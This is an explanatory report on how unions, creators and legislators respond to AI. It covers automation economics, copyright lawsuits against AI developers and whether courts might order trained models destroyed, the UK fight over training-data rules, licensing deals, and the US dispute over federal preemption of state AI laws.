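Most economists would object that limits on automation make society poorer. If a machine can unload a ship with fewer people, the same cargo arrives at lower cost and the dockers can do other useful work. Under a ban, importers pay more to move goods and pass some of the cost to shoppers, many of whom earn less than a docker. Each shopper would save too little from automation to notice, so shoppers don't campaign for it, while the dockers have a strong reason to strike against it.

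Goldman Sachs economists estimated in *How Will AI Affect the Global Workforce?* (2025) that generative AI would eventually raise labor productivity in rich countries by around 15%. They thought wide adoption might displace 6 to 7% of US workers, but expected most of the resulting unemployment to be temporary. On these figures, a country that kept every threatened job would give up a lot of income to prevent a much smaller and shorter loss.

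Labor replies that the income from higher productivity doesn't automatically reach the people whose work changes. Humlum and Vestergaard estimated that only 3 to 7% of the productivity gains from chatbots had reached workers as higher earnings. Workers who lose their jobs can also earn much less for years. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan, in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), followed long-serving employees in Pennsylvania who lost their jobs when their firms shrank. Five years later, they still earned about 25% less than they otherwise would have.

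Economists often answer that governments should allow the automation and compensate the losers through taxes and benefits. This would be better than a ban if governments did it. But a docker deciding whether to strike has little reason to count on a benefit that no legislature has passed, and she loses most of her power to demand one once the automated cranes are in place.

Unions can also accept new machines in exchange for a share of the gains. In 1960 the longshoremen's union on the US West Coast accepted new cargo-handling machinery in return for about $5 million a year from employers, which paid for early retirement and guaranteed earnings for existing dockers. Shippers got cheaper cargo handling. Younger workers did less well because there were fewer jobs for them.

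The gains from automation are sometimes smaller than the objection assumes. McKinsey's *The future of automated ports* (2018) found that automation cut ports' operating costs by 15 to 35% but also reduced their productivity by 7 to 15%. A union that resists such automation deprives the public of little. But if a machine is clearly better, a permanent ban is hard to justify to everyone who pays for it. An agreement like Oakland's, or a payment like the one in 1960, protects the present workforce at lower cost to others.

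The economic argument assumes that the machine delivers the same product more cheaply. That assumption fits a film less well than a container, because many viewers may care whether a person wrote the script or played the part. The actors' clause on synthetic performers partly reflects this, since it allows a synthetic performer that adds something to the film.

### Why the contracts leave model training alone

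A union's power comes from its members' ability to stop working. If screenwriters strike, Disney loses scripts, but OpenAI can keep training its next model. US labor law also requires employers to bargain over pay, hours and working conditions, but lets them make many basic business decisions alone. A union can often bargain only over the effects of those decisions, as at Kaiser.

Ownership is another obstacle because studios usually hold the copyright in the scripts they commission. The writer of a film therefore generally cannot decide whether to license her script to an AI company, though her union can ask the studio for a share of the fee. If a developer copies the script from a pirate site instead, there is no license for the studio to report.

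A studio could therefore obey every AI clause in its contracts while a developer trains a model that writes good screenplays. The studio would still have to pay its WGA writers as the contract requires. But a company with no union contract could use the same model to make films without writers, and if those films sold well, the studio would have less money and fewer jobs to bargain over.

Unions have therefore sought restrictions outside their contracts. WGA East lobbies against AI companies' use of writers' work, some unions support a halt to new data centers, and SAG-AFTRA has signed joint statements on AI with groups outside the industry. Copyright law determines whether a developer needs permission to train on a script.

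## Copyright lawsuits and the question of destroying trained models

Copyright owners can decide who may copy their work and sue anyone who copies it without permission. Authors, news publishers and music groups have sued several of the largest AI developers on this basis. US courts can order the destruction of infringing copies, so a copyright suit could in principle force a developer to destroy a frontier model. No court appears to have ordered this so far. In the largest settlement, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion and destroy pirated books, but its commercial models stayed in service.

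### Where the copying happens

A developer may infringe copyright when it acquires a work, for example by downloading it from a pirate site. It copies the work again while preparing the data and training the model. Later, the model may reproduce part of the work for a user. Some rights holders also claim that the trained model is itself an illegal copy, because it has memorized their work well enough to reproduce it. A court that agreed would have a much stronger reason to order the model destroyed.

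In the US, developers rely mainly on fair use, a defense that permits some copying without permission. Judges weigh four factors:

- the purpose of the copying, including whether it is commercial and whether it is "transformative", which roughly means that it does something new with the work instead of replacing it
- the nature of the work, since fiction gets more protection than factual writing
- how much of the work the copier took
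- the effect on the market for the work, or on its value

Judges apply these factors to each use separately, so a developer can win on training and still lose on how it got the books, as Anthropic did.

### Bartz v. Anthropic

Three authors, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic in August 2024. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), the company built its library by downloading over seven million pirated copies of books, mostly from Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. From 2024 it also bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper. It meant to keep all the files forever, whether or not it trained on them.

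Judge William Alsup ruled that training on the books was fair use. Anthropic had used them to work out statistical relationships between pieces of text, which he considered highly transformative, and the authors did not allege that Claude had given users any infringing text. Scanning the purchased books was also fair use, because each digital copy replaced a paper one. But he found that Anthropic had no right to keep a permanent library of pirated books, and that buying some of the same titles later did not excuse the theft.

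Alsup assumed for the sake of argument that the trained models contained compressed copies of the books. He still found the training lawful, so on his reasoning a model can contain copies of books without infringing copyright.

Judge Alsup was less clear about a developer that pirates books, trains on them and deletes them at once. *Judge Alsup grants partial summary judgment to Anthropic* (2025), from ChatGPT Is Eating the World, quotes him calling such piracy "inherently, irredeemably infringing" when the books were available to buy. But he did not have to decide the point, because Anthropic had kept its copies.

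The case was due to go to trial over the pirated library, but the parties settled first. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case, gave final approval in July 2026. Her *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the number of eligible works as 482,460. The $1.5 billion settlement works out to about $3,109 per work.

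The payment depends on fees and on how many owners file a claim. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reproduces a calculation by the novelist Courtney Milan, in which lawyers' fees and other costs take about $122.5 million, leaving roughly $1,377.5 million. Owners claimed 440,490 works, so each would receive about $3,127. An author whose publishing contract is still in force usually splits this equally with the publisher and gets about $1,564.

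Most of the seven million pirated files led to no payment under the settlement. Many were duplicates or not books, according to Publishers Weekly's *Anthropic agrees to pay $1.5 billion to settle copyright lawsuit*, and many titles had never been registered with the US Copyright Office.

The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) requires Anthropic to destroy the files it downloaded from Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, along with any copies that originate from them. Anthropic must do so within 30 days after final judgment, unless it has a legal duty to preserve the material. It may keep its scans of purchased books.

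The agreement does not mention destroying any model. One could argue that a model that memorized a pirated book is a copy originating from it, but Anthropic stated that none of the language models it had released commercially had any part of either collection in their training data. Alsup found that Anthropic had trained some language models on portions of both collections, so these were presumably research models it never sold. Neither the destruction clause nor Anthropic's statement covers Books3, a third pirated collection, of 196,640 books, that the company had downloaded.

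One author objected to the settlement because she wanted the court to order the deletion of AI models. Martínez-Olguín rejected the objection because deletion went beyond the remedies available under the settlement. The settlement gives Anthropic no license for future training, and authors can still sue over what Claude produces. According to Writer Beware, about 100 authors and publishers who opted out have filed their own suits, and several appeals over fees and other terms could delay payment.

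### Harm to the market for books and news

The plaintiffs in *Bartz* argued that AI training would produce an explosion of works competing with their own. Judge Alsup assumed this was true but compared it to teaching schoolchildren to write well, which also creates competitors. In his view, copyright does not protect authors from that kind of competition.

Two days later, in the same court, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected the comparison in *Kadrey v. Meta*. Meta had trained its Llama models on books from pirate libraries. Chhabria pointed out that teaching a child to write does not let one person produce countless competing books with hardly any time or effort. Such competing books might not take many sales from a famous novelist, whose readers want her work specifically, but they could prevent an unknown novelist from ever being noticed.

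This harm is called market dilution. Meta won anyway because the 13 authors gave the judge almost no evidence of it. But Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026) notes that he warned that dilution could defeat a fair use defense in a better-developed case.

Chhabria's side of the argument about schoolchildren is stronger, because the number of competing books matters a great deal to someone trying to sell one. It is less clear whether copyright law should count sales an author loses to books that copy nothing from their own. Market dilution is the copyright argument closest to the jobs argument, but a model trained only on licensed novels could flood the market just as badly.

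In September 2026, the Third Circuit issued the first federal appeals court ruling on AI training and fair use, in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*. Ross Intelligence had built a legal search engine to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's research service. It trained the tool on about 25,000 memos that a contractor had prepared using Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of the legal points in a court decision. The court ruled that this was not fair use.

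The Third Circuit's reasoning is unfavorable to AI developers in two ways. According to National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training*, the court counted harm to a growing market for licensing headnotes as training data. Alsup had assumed that a similar market could develop for books, but held that authors had no right to it. The court also stressed that Ross could have trained on the freely available court opinions, and that "ease is not a justification for copying". Anthropic could also have trained without the authors' books, though at greater expense.

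But Ross's tool only found existing passages and wrote nothing new. According to National Law Review's *Headnote to Self*, the judges distinguished it from generative AI and described the dispute as "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Their ruling does not bind the New York and California courts hearing most of the major cases.

The most closely watched of these is *New York Times v. OpenAI*. The newspaper sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other publishers have since joined the case. Together, they claim infringement of 10.8 million works. On November 2, 2026, they were still waiting to hear whether the judge would decide the main issues without a trial, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

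News publishers object to retrieval-augmented generation as well as training. In retrieval-augmented generation, a chatbot looks up current articles and uses them to write an answer. A reader who gets the news this way may never open the articles. In a brief described in PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026), the publishers argue that neither training nor retrieval is fair use.

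The publishers have stronger evidence of lost business than the authors in *Kadrey* did. Digiday's *Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense* describes internal documents in which Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, called OpenAI's products "largely substitutive" for publishers. Microsoft also found that people were 83 to 93% less likely to click through to the Times and the Daily News from its Copilot chatbot than from ordinary Bing search. This is good evidence that chatbots replace visits to news sites, but weaker evidence about the effect of training, because a chatbot could look up and summarize today's news even if nobody had trained it on old articles.

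OpenAI answers that training is transformative and that verbatim copying is rare. Its expert found 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats, or about one in 830,000, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). That figure comes from one side of the case and would not include close paraphrases or summaries that let readers skip the article.

The US government supports OpenAI in the New York Times' copyright case. The Justice Department told the court that the benefits of training language models "far outweigh any competitive harm", in a brief quoted in ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Backs OpenAI In New York Times' Copyright Case* (2026). The Times replied that AI companies "simply need to pay fairly" for what they use.

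### Is a trained model an illegal copy?

Two European courts gave opposite answers in November 2025, in cases about very different models.

In London, Getty Images sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on millions of photographs. During the trial, Getty dropped its main claim about training because it could not show that the training had taken place in Britain. It still argued that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. The High Court disagreed, because the model's weights did not store or reproduce any of the photographs. Getty won only a narrow trademark claim, over images that showed its watermarks, and later got permission to appeal the copyright ruling.

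A week later, a Munich court ruled mostly in favor of GEMA, which manages music rights in Germany. GEMA argued that OpenAI's models had memorized song lyrics and recited them in response to simple prompts, according to CMS. The court held that the memorized lyrics were copies inside the model. OpenAI relied on the European exception for text and data mining, which lets people copy works for computer analysis. But the judges found that keeping a whole song in a finished model no longer served any analysis, as Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* explains.

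The evidence partly explains the difference between the rulings. ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics almost word for word, while the London judge made no comparable finding that Stable Diffusion stored Getty's photographs. A model can memorize a famous song that appears on thousands of websites and retain nothing recognizable of an obscure photograph. Courts that look closely at memorization may therefore rule differently on different works in the same model.

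The Munich court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing nine songs, "both in the model and in outputs". According to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026), each violation could bring a fine of up to €250,000. OpenAI must also disclose how much it used the lyrics and what it earned from them, and pay damages.

The Munich ruling in GEMA v OpenAI is probably the closest a court has come to ordering changes to a large model on copyright grounds. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* suggests that OpenAI might comply with output filters, licenses or a retrained version, since developers cannot easily remove a text from a finished model. A filter would stop ChatGPT from showing users the disputed lyrics but leave them in the model. If a higher court reads the order strictly, OpenAI would have to license the songs, retrain the model or stop offering it in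 Germany. Licensing the nine songs would be by far the cheapest option. OpenAI appealed in December 2025, according to MME (2026).

### What infringement can cost

In the US, a copyright owner who wins can claim either actual losses plus the infringer's profits, or statutory damages, which require no proof of loss. Statutory damages are normally available only if the owner registered the work before the infringement began, or soon after publication. The judge or jury sets one sum for each work, however many times the developer copied it.

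The usual range is $750 to $30,000. It rises to $150,000 if the infringement was willful and can fall to $200 if the infringer had no reason to think it was doing anything wrong. For the 482,460 works in *Bartz*, the possible totals differ enormously:

| Award per work | When it applies | Total for 482,460 works |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | Minimum for an innocent infringer | $96 million |
| $750 | Ordinary minimum | $362 million |
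| About $3,109 | The settlement | $1.5 billion |
| $30,000 | Ordinary maximum | $14.5 billion |
| $150,000 | Maximum for willful infringement | $72.4 billion |

The lowest figure was unlikely because Alsup found that Anthropic knew it was downloading pirated books. The highest was also doubtful. Martínez-Olguín noted that courts have said enormous statutory awards to a large class may be unconstitutional, so a bigger verdict might not have survived an appeal.

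The ordinary minimum for the 10.8 million works in the Times case would total $8.1 billion. The actual figure could be much lower because courts may count a whole issue of a newspaper as one work.

Damages on this scale give any developer a good reason to avoid pirate sites and could ruin a small company, but a developer that can afford them keeps its model.

### Injunctions and destruction

To restrict the model itself, a rights holder has to ask for an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it. The Supreme Court set out the test in *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a patent case whose test courts also apply to copyright. The claimant must show that:

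- it has suffered an injury that cannot be undone
- money would not be adequate compensation
- the hardship to each side, taken together, favors an order
- an order would not harm the public interest

Proving infringement does not guarantee any of this. A publisher might argue that readers who have switched to a chatbot will never come back and that nobody can calculate the loss. The developer would point to publishers that have accepted money for the same use.

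The publishers' argument against fair use further weakens their case for an injunction. If they prove that a market for training licenses exists, that helps them show that unlicensed training harms it. But the existence of that market also suggests that a court could work out a fair price and order the developer to pay it instead of granting an injunction.

A foreign ruling suggests how a judge might weigh the public interest. In July 2026, the Delhi High Court refused to restrict OpenAI while a suit by the news agency ANI continues. The Decoder's *Delhi High Court hands OpenAI a win* reports that ANI had not produced any verbatim copy of an article. The judge also found no economic harm and considered language models useful for education, research and accessibility. His decision was provisional and applied Indian law, but an American judge would hear similar arguments.

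Section 503 of the US Copyright Act allows a court, at the end of a case, to order the destruction "or other reasonable disposition" of copies that someone made or used illegally. The court may also order this for printing plates, master recordings and other articles that can be used to reproduce those copies.

Pirated book files clearly fit this rule. A model could also fit if the rights holder persuaded the court that it is an infringing copy, as GEMA did in Munich, or that it resembles a printing plate because it can produce infringing copies. The Times's original complaint sought the destruction of all GPT and other language models that incorporate its work.

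The comparison with a printing plate is weak if OpenAI's figures are right. A plate for a pirated novel has no other use, while a model that reproduces an article once in 830,000 chats is used almost entirely for other things. And if a court follows Alsup and treats the training as fair use, any copies inside the model are lawful and section 503 does not apply to them.

### The Federal Trade Commission's deletion orders

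US companies have had to delete AI models before, though not for breaking copyright law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and privacy rules, has obtained several such orders since 2019.

In 2021 the FTC settled with Everalbum, the company behind a photo storage app. The agency said Everalbum had misled users about facial recognition and kept their photos after they closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete the photos and the facial recognition models it had developed with them. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms built with data that its app had collected from children without their parents' consent. A 2023 settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid included a similar requirement.

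The reasoning behind these orders would be very useful to an author suing over copyright. The FTC only had to show that the company had built the model with data it should not have had, not that the model contained anyone's photo. If the company had kept the model, it would have kept the benefit of breaking the rules.

But these were settlements, so no court ruled on whether the FTC could impose such an order on a company that fought it. The models were also small and specialized, and few people outside the companies depended on them. The FTC does not enforce copyright, and an administration that backs OpenAI against the Times seems unlikely to ask for ChatGPT's models to be deleted over news articles.

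### Would a court delete a frontier model?

The best argument for deletion is that copyright includes the right to refuse permission. If a developer can use a book anyway, lose in court and keep the model after paying a sum that a judge considers reasonable, then the author never really had that right. Damages may also fail to deter a company that expects to earn far more from the model. The case would be strongest against a developer that knowingly trained on pirated books and whose model still reproduces them.

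Deletion is also technically simple when the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, though it would not work for models like Llama, whose weights Meta has published.

Still, a judge would have plenty of reasons to refuse. Any one author's books make up a tiny part of the training data, and deleting the model would harm customers who did nothing wrong. Under Section 503, a court "may" order destruction, so the judge can choose something milder. She could order the developer to filter the model's outputs, delete the pirated files, pay a continuing royalty or leave the works out of its next model. She might also give the developer a year to train a replacement before withdrawing the old model.

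For these reasons, an American court will probably not order the deletion of a widely used frontier model if it can find another adequate remedy. But even a small chance of deletion lets rights holders ask for a higher license fee, because deletion would cost a developer so much more than a license. Most would presumably drop their demand for deletion once the developer paid.

### What a complete victory would restrict

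If the Times won on every point and the courts held that all unlicensed training on copyrighted work was illegal, buying and scanning a book would no longer be enough, and a developer would need the copyright owner's permission. It could still use works whose copyright has expired, license large archives, pay people to write new material or generate text with a lawfully trained model. Alsup accepted that Anthropic could have trained its models without the authors' books, or any books at all, if it had spent more on writers, engineers and electricity.

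The developer could then train a replacement for the deleted model. Collecting fresh data could take much longer than training, so the rollback might last a year or more. Some safety advocates are interested in copyright suits partly because of such delays. But with newer chips and methods, the replacement could be more capable than the original.

Anthropic has given a reason to expect a larger effect. It told Alsup that negotiating with so many rights holders would cost more than their works were worth to it, and might lead it to stop developing the technology altogether. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying this, but negotiating would be a real problem for text from the open web, which belongs to millions of people, most of whom would be hard to find. A strict rule could make pre-training data much scarcer for several years.

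The rule would affect some developers far more than others. A large company can afford to license archives, and may already have its users' permission to train on what they post. A university or a startup usually has neither advantage, so the rule could leave fewer organisations developing frontier AI. Developers could also train in countries with looser rules. If the Getty ruling stands, they could offer the finished model in Britain without infringing copyright there, provided the model does not store the works.

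The rule would have the least effect on post-training, the source of many recent gains. In reinforcement learning, the model often attempts mathematics and programming problems, and a computer checks its answers. A developer could keep improving a model this way without copying more books.

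## The British campaign over training data, and the turn to licensing

Courts decide case by case whether a developer needed permission to train on a copyrighted work, but a legislature can settle the question for everyone. In December 2024 the British government proposed to let AI companies train on copyrighted work unless the owner objected. Writers, musicians and performers campaigned against the proposal, and by March 2026 ministers had dropped it as their preferred plan. At the start of December 2026, Britain still did not have the disclosure law that the campaigners wanted.

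### The proposed exception

British law already let researchers copy works for computer analysis if their purpose was non-commercial. The government wanted to extend this text and data mining exception to commercial AI, with an opt-out for copyright owners. The UK Government's *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress under Section 137* (2025) lists this as one of four options in its consultation. The others were to leave the law alone, to require a license in every case, and to allow data mining with no opt-out.

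The government's preferred option would have let developers train on a work unless its owner objected. A photographer can mark the pictures on her own website as off limits, but not the copies other people have posted. She also can't tell whether a developer respected her choice unless it discloses what it trained on. The government planned transparency measures, but most creators still considered an opt-out impractical, and they objected to AI companies using their work for free to compete with them.

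Some people in AI disliked the plan for the opposite reason. They thought it would be stricter than other countries' rules and so would not attract developers to Britain, according to the UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Of the 10,112 people and organizations that responded online, 88% wanted licenses to be required in all cases and only 3% supported the government's plan. These figures show how well creators had organized but don't measure public opinion, because creators responded in much larger numbers than technology companies and over 3,000 responses used template letters.

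### The fight in the House of Lords

Beeban Kidron, a former film producer and independent member of the House of Lords, led the campaign in Parliament through the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which was mostly about other uses of data. The Lords can amend a bill, but the elected House of Commons usually prevails.

In January 2025 the Lords voted 145 to 126 for amendments that would have made AI companies follow British copyright law wherever they were based (Alliance News, *UK government defeat in Lords over protecting copyright from AI*, 2025). The government removed them in the Commons. Ministers said they did not want to legislate "piecemeal" before finishing their work on the consultation.

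A new version of the amendment in May focused on disclosure. It would have required ministers to make developers publish details of the copyrighted material they used, from pre-training to retrieval-augmented generation, so that owners could find their own works (Digital Policy Alert, *Amendment 49B to Data (Use and Access) Bill including copyright protection regulation*). Peers supported the amendment by 272 votes to 125 (Decision Marketing, *Data reforms hit as Lords mount revolt over AI copyright*).

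More than 400 artists, including Paul McCartney, Elton John and Dua Lipa, signed an open letter that Kidron coordinated that month. Bird & Bird describes it as a request for meaningful control over how AI developers use creators' work. It was separate from the letter that a similar number of entertainment figures had sent to the US government.

The Commons rejected the disclosure amendment, and on May 19 the Lords passed a revised one by 287 to 118. The Commons rejected that too, and the only reason given in UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* is that it would "involve charges on public funds". Kidron then proposed a much less demanding final version, which would have required ministers to report on the scale of infringement and bring forward a draft bill on transparency. The Lords backed it by 242 to 116, according to Decision Marketing's *Peers stand firm as data reforms ‘ping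 pong’ continues*, but the government would not accept it.

Kidron told the Lords that it "makes no sense to refuse to take a power just in case" (Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate* (2025)). Her complaint was fair, because her last amendment let ministers decide what the disclosure rules should be. Even the earlier versions of the amendment would not have halted training.

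The two houses agreed the bill on June 11. Part 7 of the Act gave ministers nine months to publish a report with proposals on disclosure, licensing and enforcement, including for AI systems developed abroad, but it did not require developers to disclose anything.

### What ministers did in 2026

The report came out on March 18, 2026. In UK Parliament's *Copyright and AI Progress* (2026), Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said the government "no longer has a preferred option". Ministers had too little evidence about how copyright affected AI development in Britain, and wanted to see how lawsuits and new rules abroad turned out. They would work with industry on best practice for disclosure and leave the licensing market alone for now.

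Leaving the law unchanged still gave creators some protection. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin in *The Manchester Creative Industries AI Summit* (2026), the government's report concluded that several stages of AI development probably infringe copyright if a company carries them out in Britain without permission. But the largest developers mostly train their models elsewhere, so the rule has little effect on them. Lewis Silkin does not expect the Court of Appeal to decide before 2027 whether a company can infringe by bringing a foreign-trained model into Britain.

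Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July and moved responsibility for AI and copyright among ministers. By October 13, Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons culture committee, could not tell who was in charge of it. In her letter, *AI and copyright* (House of Commons, 2026), she also asked what had happened to a consultation on digital replicas that Kendall had promised for the summer. Ten days later, the government said the consultation would start by the end of the year.

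Burnham had meanwhile convened a summit in Salford on October 9 for rights holders, regulators and AI companies. The organizers planned to present the "Manchester Principles", a draft framework under which developers would need permission for training and would find that "compliance is cheaper than breach". The principles would be a large change from the opt-out plan, but they would not bind developers unless Parliament enacted them or the developers agreed to them.

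The government was still only considering a legal duty to disclose training data in August, when it answered Edward Phelan's petition, *Protect creators' rights*. On December 3, Cambridge researcher Clementine Collett reported that ministers had not ruled out a copyright exception for commercial AI and that technology companies were still lobbying for one. News Anyway's *Cambridge report finds UK creatives want AI firms forced to disclose training* (2026) summarizes her findings, which draw on a workshop and interviews with 19 representatives of creative industry bodies.

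### What each ally wanted

The campaigners had worked as a blocking coalition, a group that unites to stop a measure without having to agree on what should replace it. Nearly all of them wanted disclosure, but for different purposes.

Publishers and record companies own large catalogs that they can license. If they know what a developer copied, they can demand payment. Many creative organizations told the government that it should require developers to disclose what they copied, which would help the organizations license their work and enforce their rights, but that it should not intervene directly in the licensing market.

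Performers wanted control over their faces and voices, which copyright does not protect. More than 5,000 members of Equity, the performers' union, signed a letter asking for a legal right to license their likeness for a specific purpose and period. They also wanted anyone, famous or not, to be able to object to an unauthorized replica. Biometric Update's *UK performers seek right to challenge unauthorized deepfakes of their likeness* lists Cate Blanchett and Judi Dench among the signers.

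Freelance writers and photographers have less to sell and less bargaining power. In June 2026 the London freelance branch of the National Union of Journalists held a meeting in Parliament on AI and journalism, which its magazine reported under the headline "No means no" (The Freelance, 2026). Their host, the MP John McDonnell, told them they were "not getting very far" toward firm commitments on new laws.

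### Who gets paid for a license

The copyright owner signs the license, and often the owner is not the person who made the work. Under Disney's December 2025 agreement with OpenAI, for example, users of OpenAI's video generator Sora would have been able to make short videos with more than 200 Disney, Marvel, Pixar and Star Wars characters for three years. Disney also planned to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and would receive warrants, which are rights to buy more shares at a set price.

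Disney owned the rights to those characters, so it did not need the consent of the artists who had designed them for it. The agreement excluded actors' likenesses and voices, which would have raised separate questions of consent. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026), OpenAI was to pay entirely in warrants, so Disney would have had no cash licensing fee to share.

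The deal lasted about three months. On March 24, 2026, OpenAI said it would discontinue Sora and wind down the partnership as part of simplifying its products. Hollywood's unions had disliked the agreement, but they did not end it.

The law professor Matthew Sag told Fortune (2025) that licensing was "much more of a win-win" than making AI companies filter out characters such as Darth Vader. For Disney and OpenAI, that was probably true. A couple of months earlier, the film studios' trade association had demanded that OpenAI curb the use of copyrighted characters in Sora, so a studio's objection can quickly turn into a business deal.

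Music companies have also turned to licensing. Universal Music Group sued the AI music generator Udio in 2024 for training on its recordings, then settled in October 2025 and licensed its music for a new service. The Line of Best Fit, a British music magazine, reports that the American Federation of Musicians has since begun legal action against Universal and Warner Music Group for moving to settle lawsuits without compensating musicians. The magazine also cites a count by the consultancy WPI Economics of 274 commercial deals between AI developers and the creative industries.

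On June 22, 2026, eleven organizations of artists, songwriters and managers published *Artists And Songwriters Must Not Be Pressured Into AI Deals*. They said major labels and publishers were writing to artists that they would be opted in to AI uses by default, and that new artists were finding AI clauses in their contracts as a standard condition of signing. Some record companies were now treating their own artists' silence as consent, the same approach British musicians had just spent more than a year fighting in a government plan.

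The organizations do not oppose licensing itself, but they want specific consent for each use, and they want artists to be able to refuse without punishment. They also want a clear statement of how the artist, the label and the AI company will divide the revenue.

Publishers' terms for authors vary widely. Collett writes that HarperCollins reportedly asks authors for permission before licensing some nonfiction books for AI training, then splits the fee with them equally. Bloomsbury is reportedly offering 20% to authors who opt in. A few other publishers are reportedly earning millions from deals that authors cannot opt out of, and some writers have found vague or anonymous payments on their royalty statements.

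There is a reasonable case for letting companies negotiate for writers and musicians. A developer wants thousands of books or songs at once, a novelist acting alone has little chance of getting a good price from Microsoft, and contacting everyone who worked on an old recording would be slow. But a publisher can negotiate without hiding the terms from its authors, and it could ask living authors for permission before including their books.

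### Consent and payment without a pause

Eighteen film, television and media professionals formed the Creators Coalition on AI in December 2025. More than 500 people signed up at its launch, including the actors Joseph Gordon-Levitt and Natasha Lyonne. The coalition says it does not oppose AI outright. On its website, quoted in PetaPixel's *Creators Coalition Will Face Down the Threat From Generative AI* (2026), it distinguishes "those who want to do this fast" from "those who want to do this right".

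The coalition's priorities are consent and payment for data, protection of jobs, safeguards against deepfakes, and human authorship. Developing AI on these terms might well take longer, but a developer could meet the first by licensing its data, then train a model just as capable as before. Phelan's petition, which more than 10,000 people signed, similarly states that it "isn't about rejecting technology".

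Licensing is a problem for anyone who hopes that creators will support a pause, because each license gives a rights holder less reason to want training stopped. It may also give the rights holder a reason to want the developer to grow. Disney's warrants, for example, would have been worth more if OpenAI's value had risen. An individual author paid a one-time fee has no such stake, but she can no longer complain that the book she licensed was copied without payment.

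A strict license requirement might still slow AI, as Anthropic warned when a group of authors sued it. Oliver Howley, a lawyer who has advised clients on licensing programs, says in Proskauer's *The UK's Copyright Report* that the practical barriers to licensing even a fraction of the usual training data are immense.

But a British rule requiring licenses would do little to slow training abroad unless it also restricted the sale of foreign-trained models in Britain. Many of the rule's supporters also want to remove the obstacles to licensing that would cause it to slow AI. In Wired-Gov's *Committee publishes Government response to AI and copyright report* (2026), Baroness Keeley, who chairs the Lords committee on communications, welcomed the government's retreat from the opt-out plan and asked it to help the new licensing market grow.

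### Refusing at any price

Payment would not satisfy a creator who would refuse every offer. Collett found in an earlier survey of British novelists that 51% thought generative AI was likely to replace their work entirely. A novelist who believes this has little reason to accept a fee for helping to build her replacement. She may also dislike having a machine imitate her writing, whatever the fee. A right to consent is useful to her only if she can refuse, and a scheme that paid her automatically would take away that choice.

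This is a good argument for letting her keep her books out of a model, but keeping them out will probably not protect her income. A developer can train instead on the novels of thousands of other writers who accepted the money. If every writer refused, the developer might have to give up on fiction or settle for a worse model. But each writer gains a fee by accepting, and one writer's refusal hardly changes what the model can do. Many could not refuse anyway, because their publishers hold the rights. To prevent the replacement she fears, she would need a limit on what AI companies may build or sell, even when they have paid for all their data.

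## The fight over federal limits on state AI laws

American states can restrict AI without waiting for Congress, and many have done so. In 2025 Republican leaders in Congress tried to pass a ten-year ban on states enforcing such laws. Musicians, dockworkers, bereaved parents, Republican governors and AI safety groups all opposed the ban, which they could do without agreeing on which AI laws the country should have. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

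### Preemption and the ten-year proposal

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides any state law that conflicts with it, which lawyers call preemption. Congress can set a floor and let states go further, as it does with the minimum wage, or set a single rule that states may not add to. The 2025 proposal was unusual because it would have blocked state laws without replacing them with federal rules.

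The House version of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's package of tax and spending measures, would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The exceptions were mainly for laws that apply to everyone. The ban would have covered existing laws as well as new ones, including those on hiring, housing and government benefits, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision*. Politicians called it an AI moratorium, but it would have paused the regulation of AI and left companies free to develop it.

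Senate Republicans could pass the package with a simple majority because it was a budget bill, but the rules for such bills exclude measures that have little to do with federal money. Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore made the ban a condition of federal funding. He first proposed to bar states that regulated AI from a $42 billion broadband fund, then limited the penalty to a new $500 million fund (Insurance Journal, 2025).

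### The case for one national standard

Companies usually offer the same AI model in every state, so different state rules can be expensive to follow. Sam Altman of OpenAI told Cruz it was "very difficult to imagine" complying with 50 sets of rules. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, points to online safety laws that require a service to check its users' ages while restricting the personal information it could use to do so. He argues in Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, that the cost is heaviest for small businesses, which may withdraw from some states.

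Another argument for federal preemption is democratic. If developers don't make a separate model for each state, a strict California law can determine what people in Ohio use, though nobody in Ohio voted for the legislators who passed it. Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio told Fortune (2025) that the Constitution gives Congress the job of regulating commerce between states. National rules make particular sense for catastrophic risk, because a dangerous model would threaten people everywhere. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah who opposes broad preemption, would leave such risks to the federal government.

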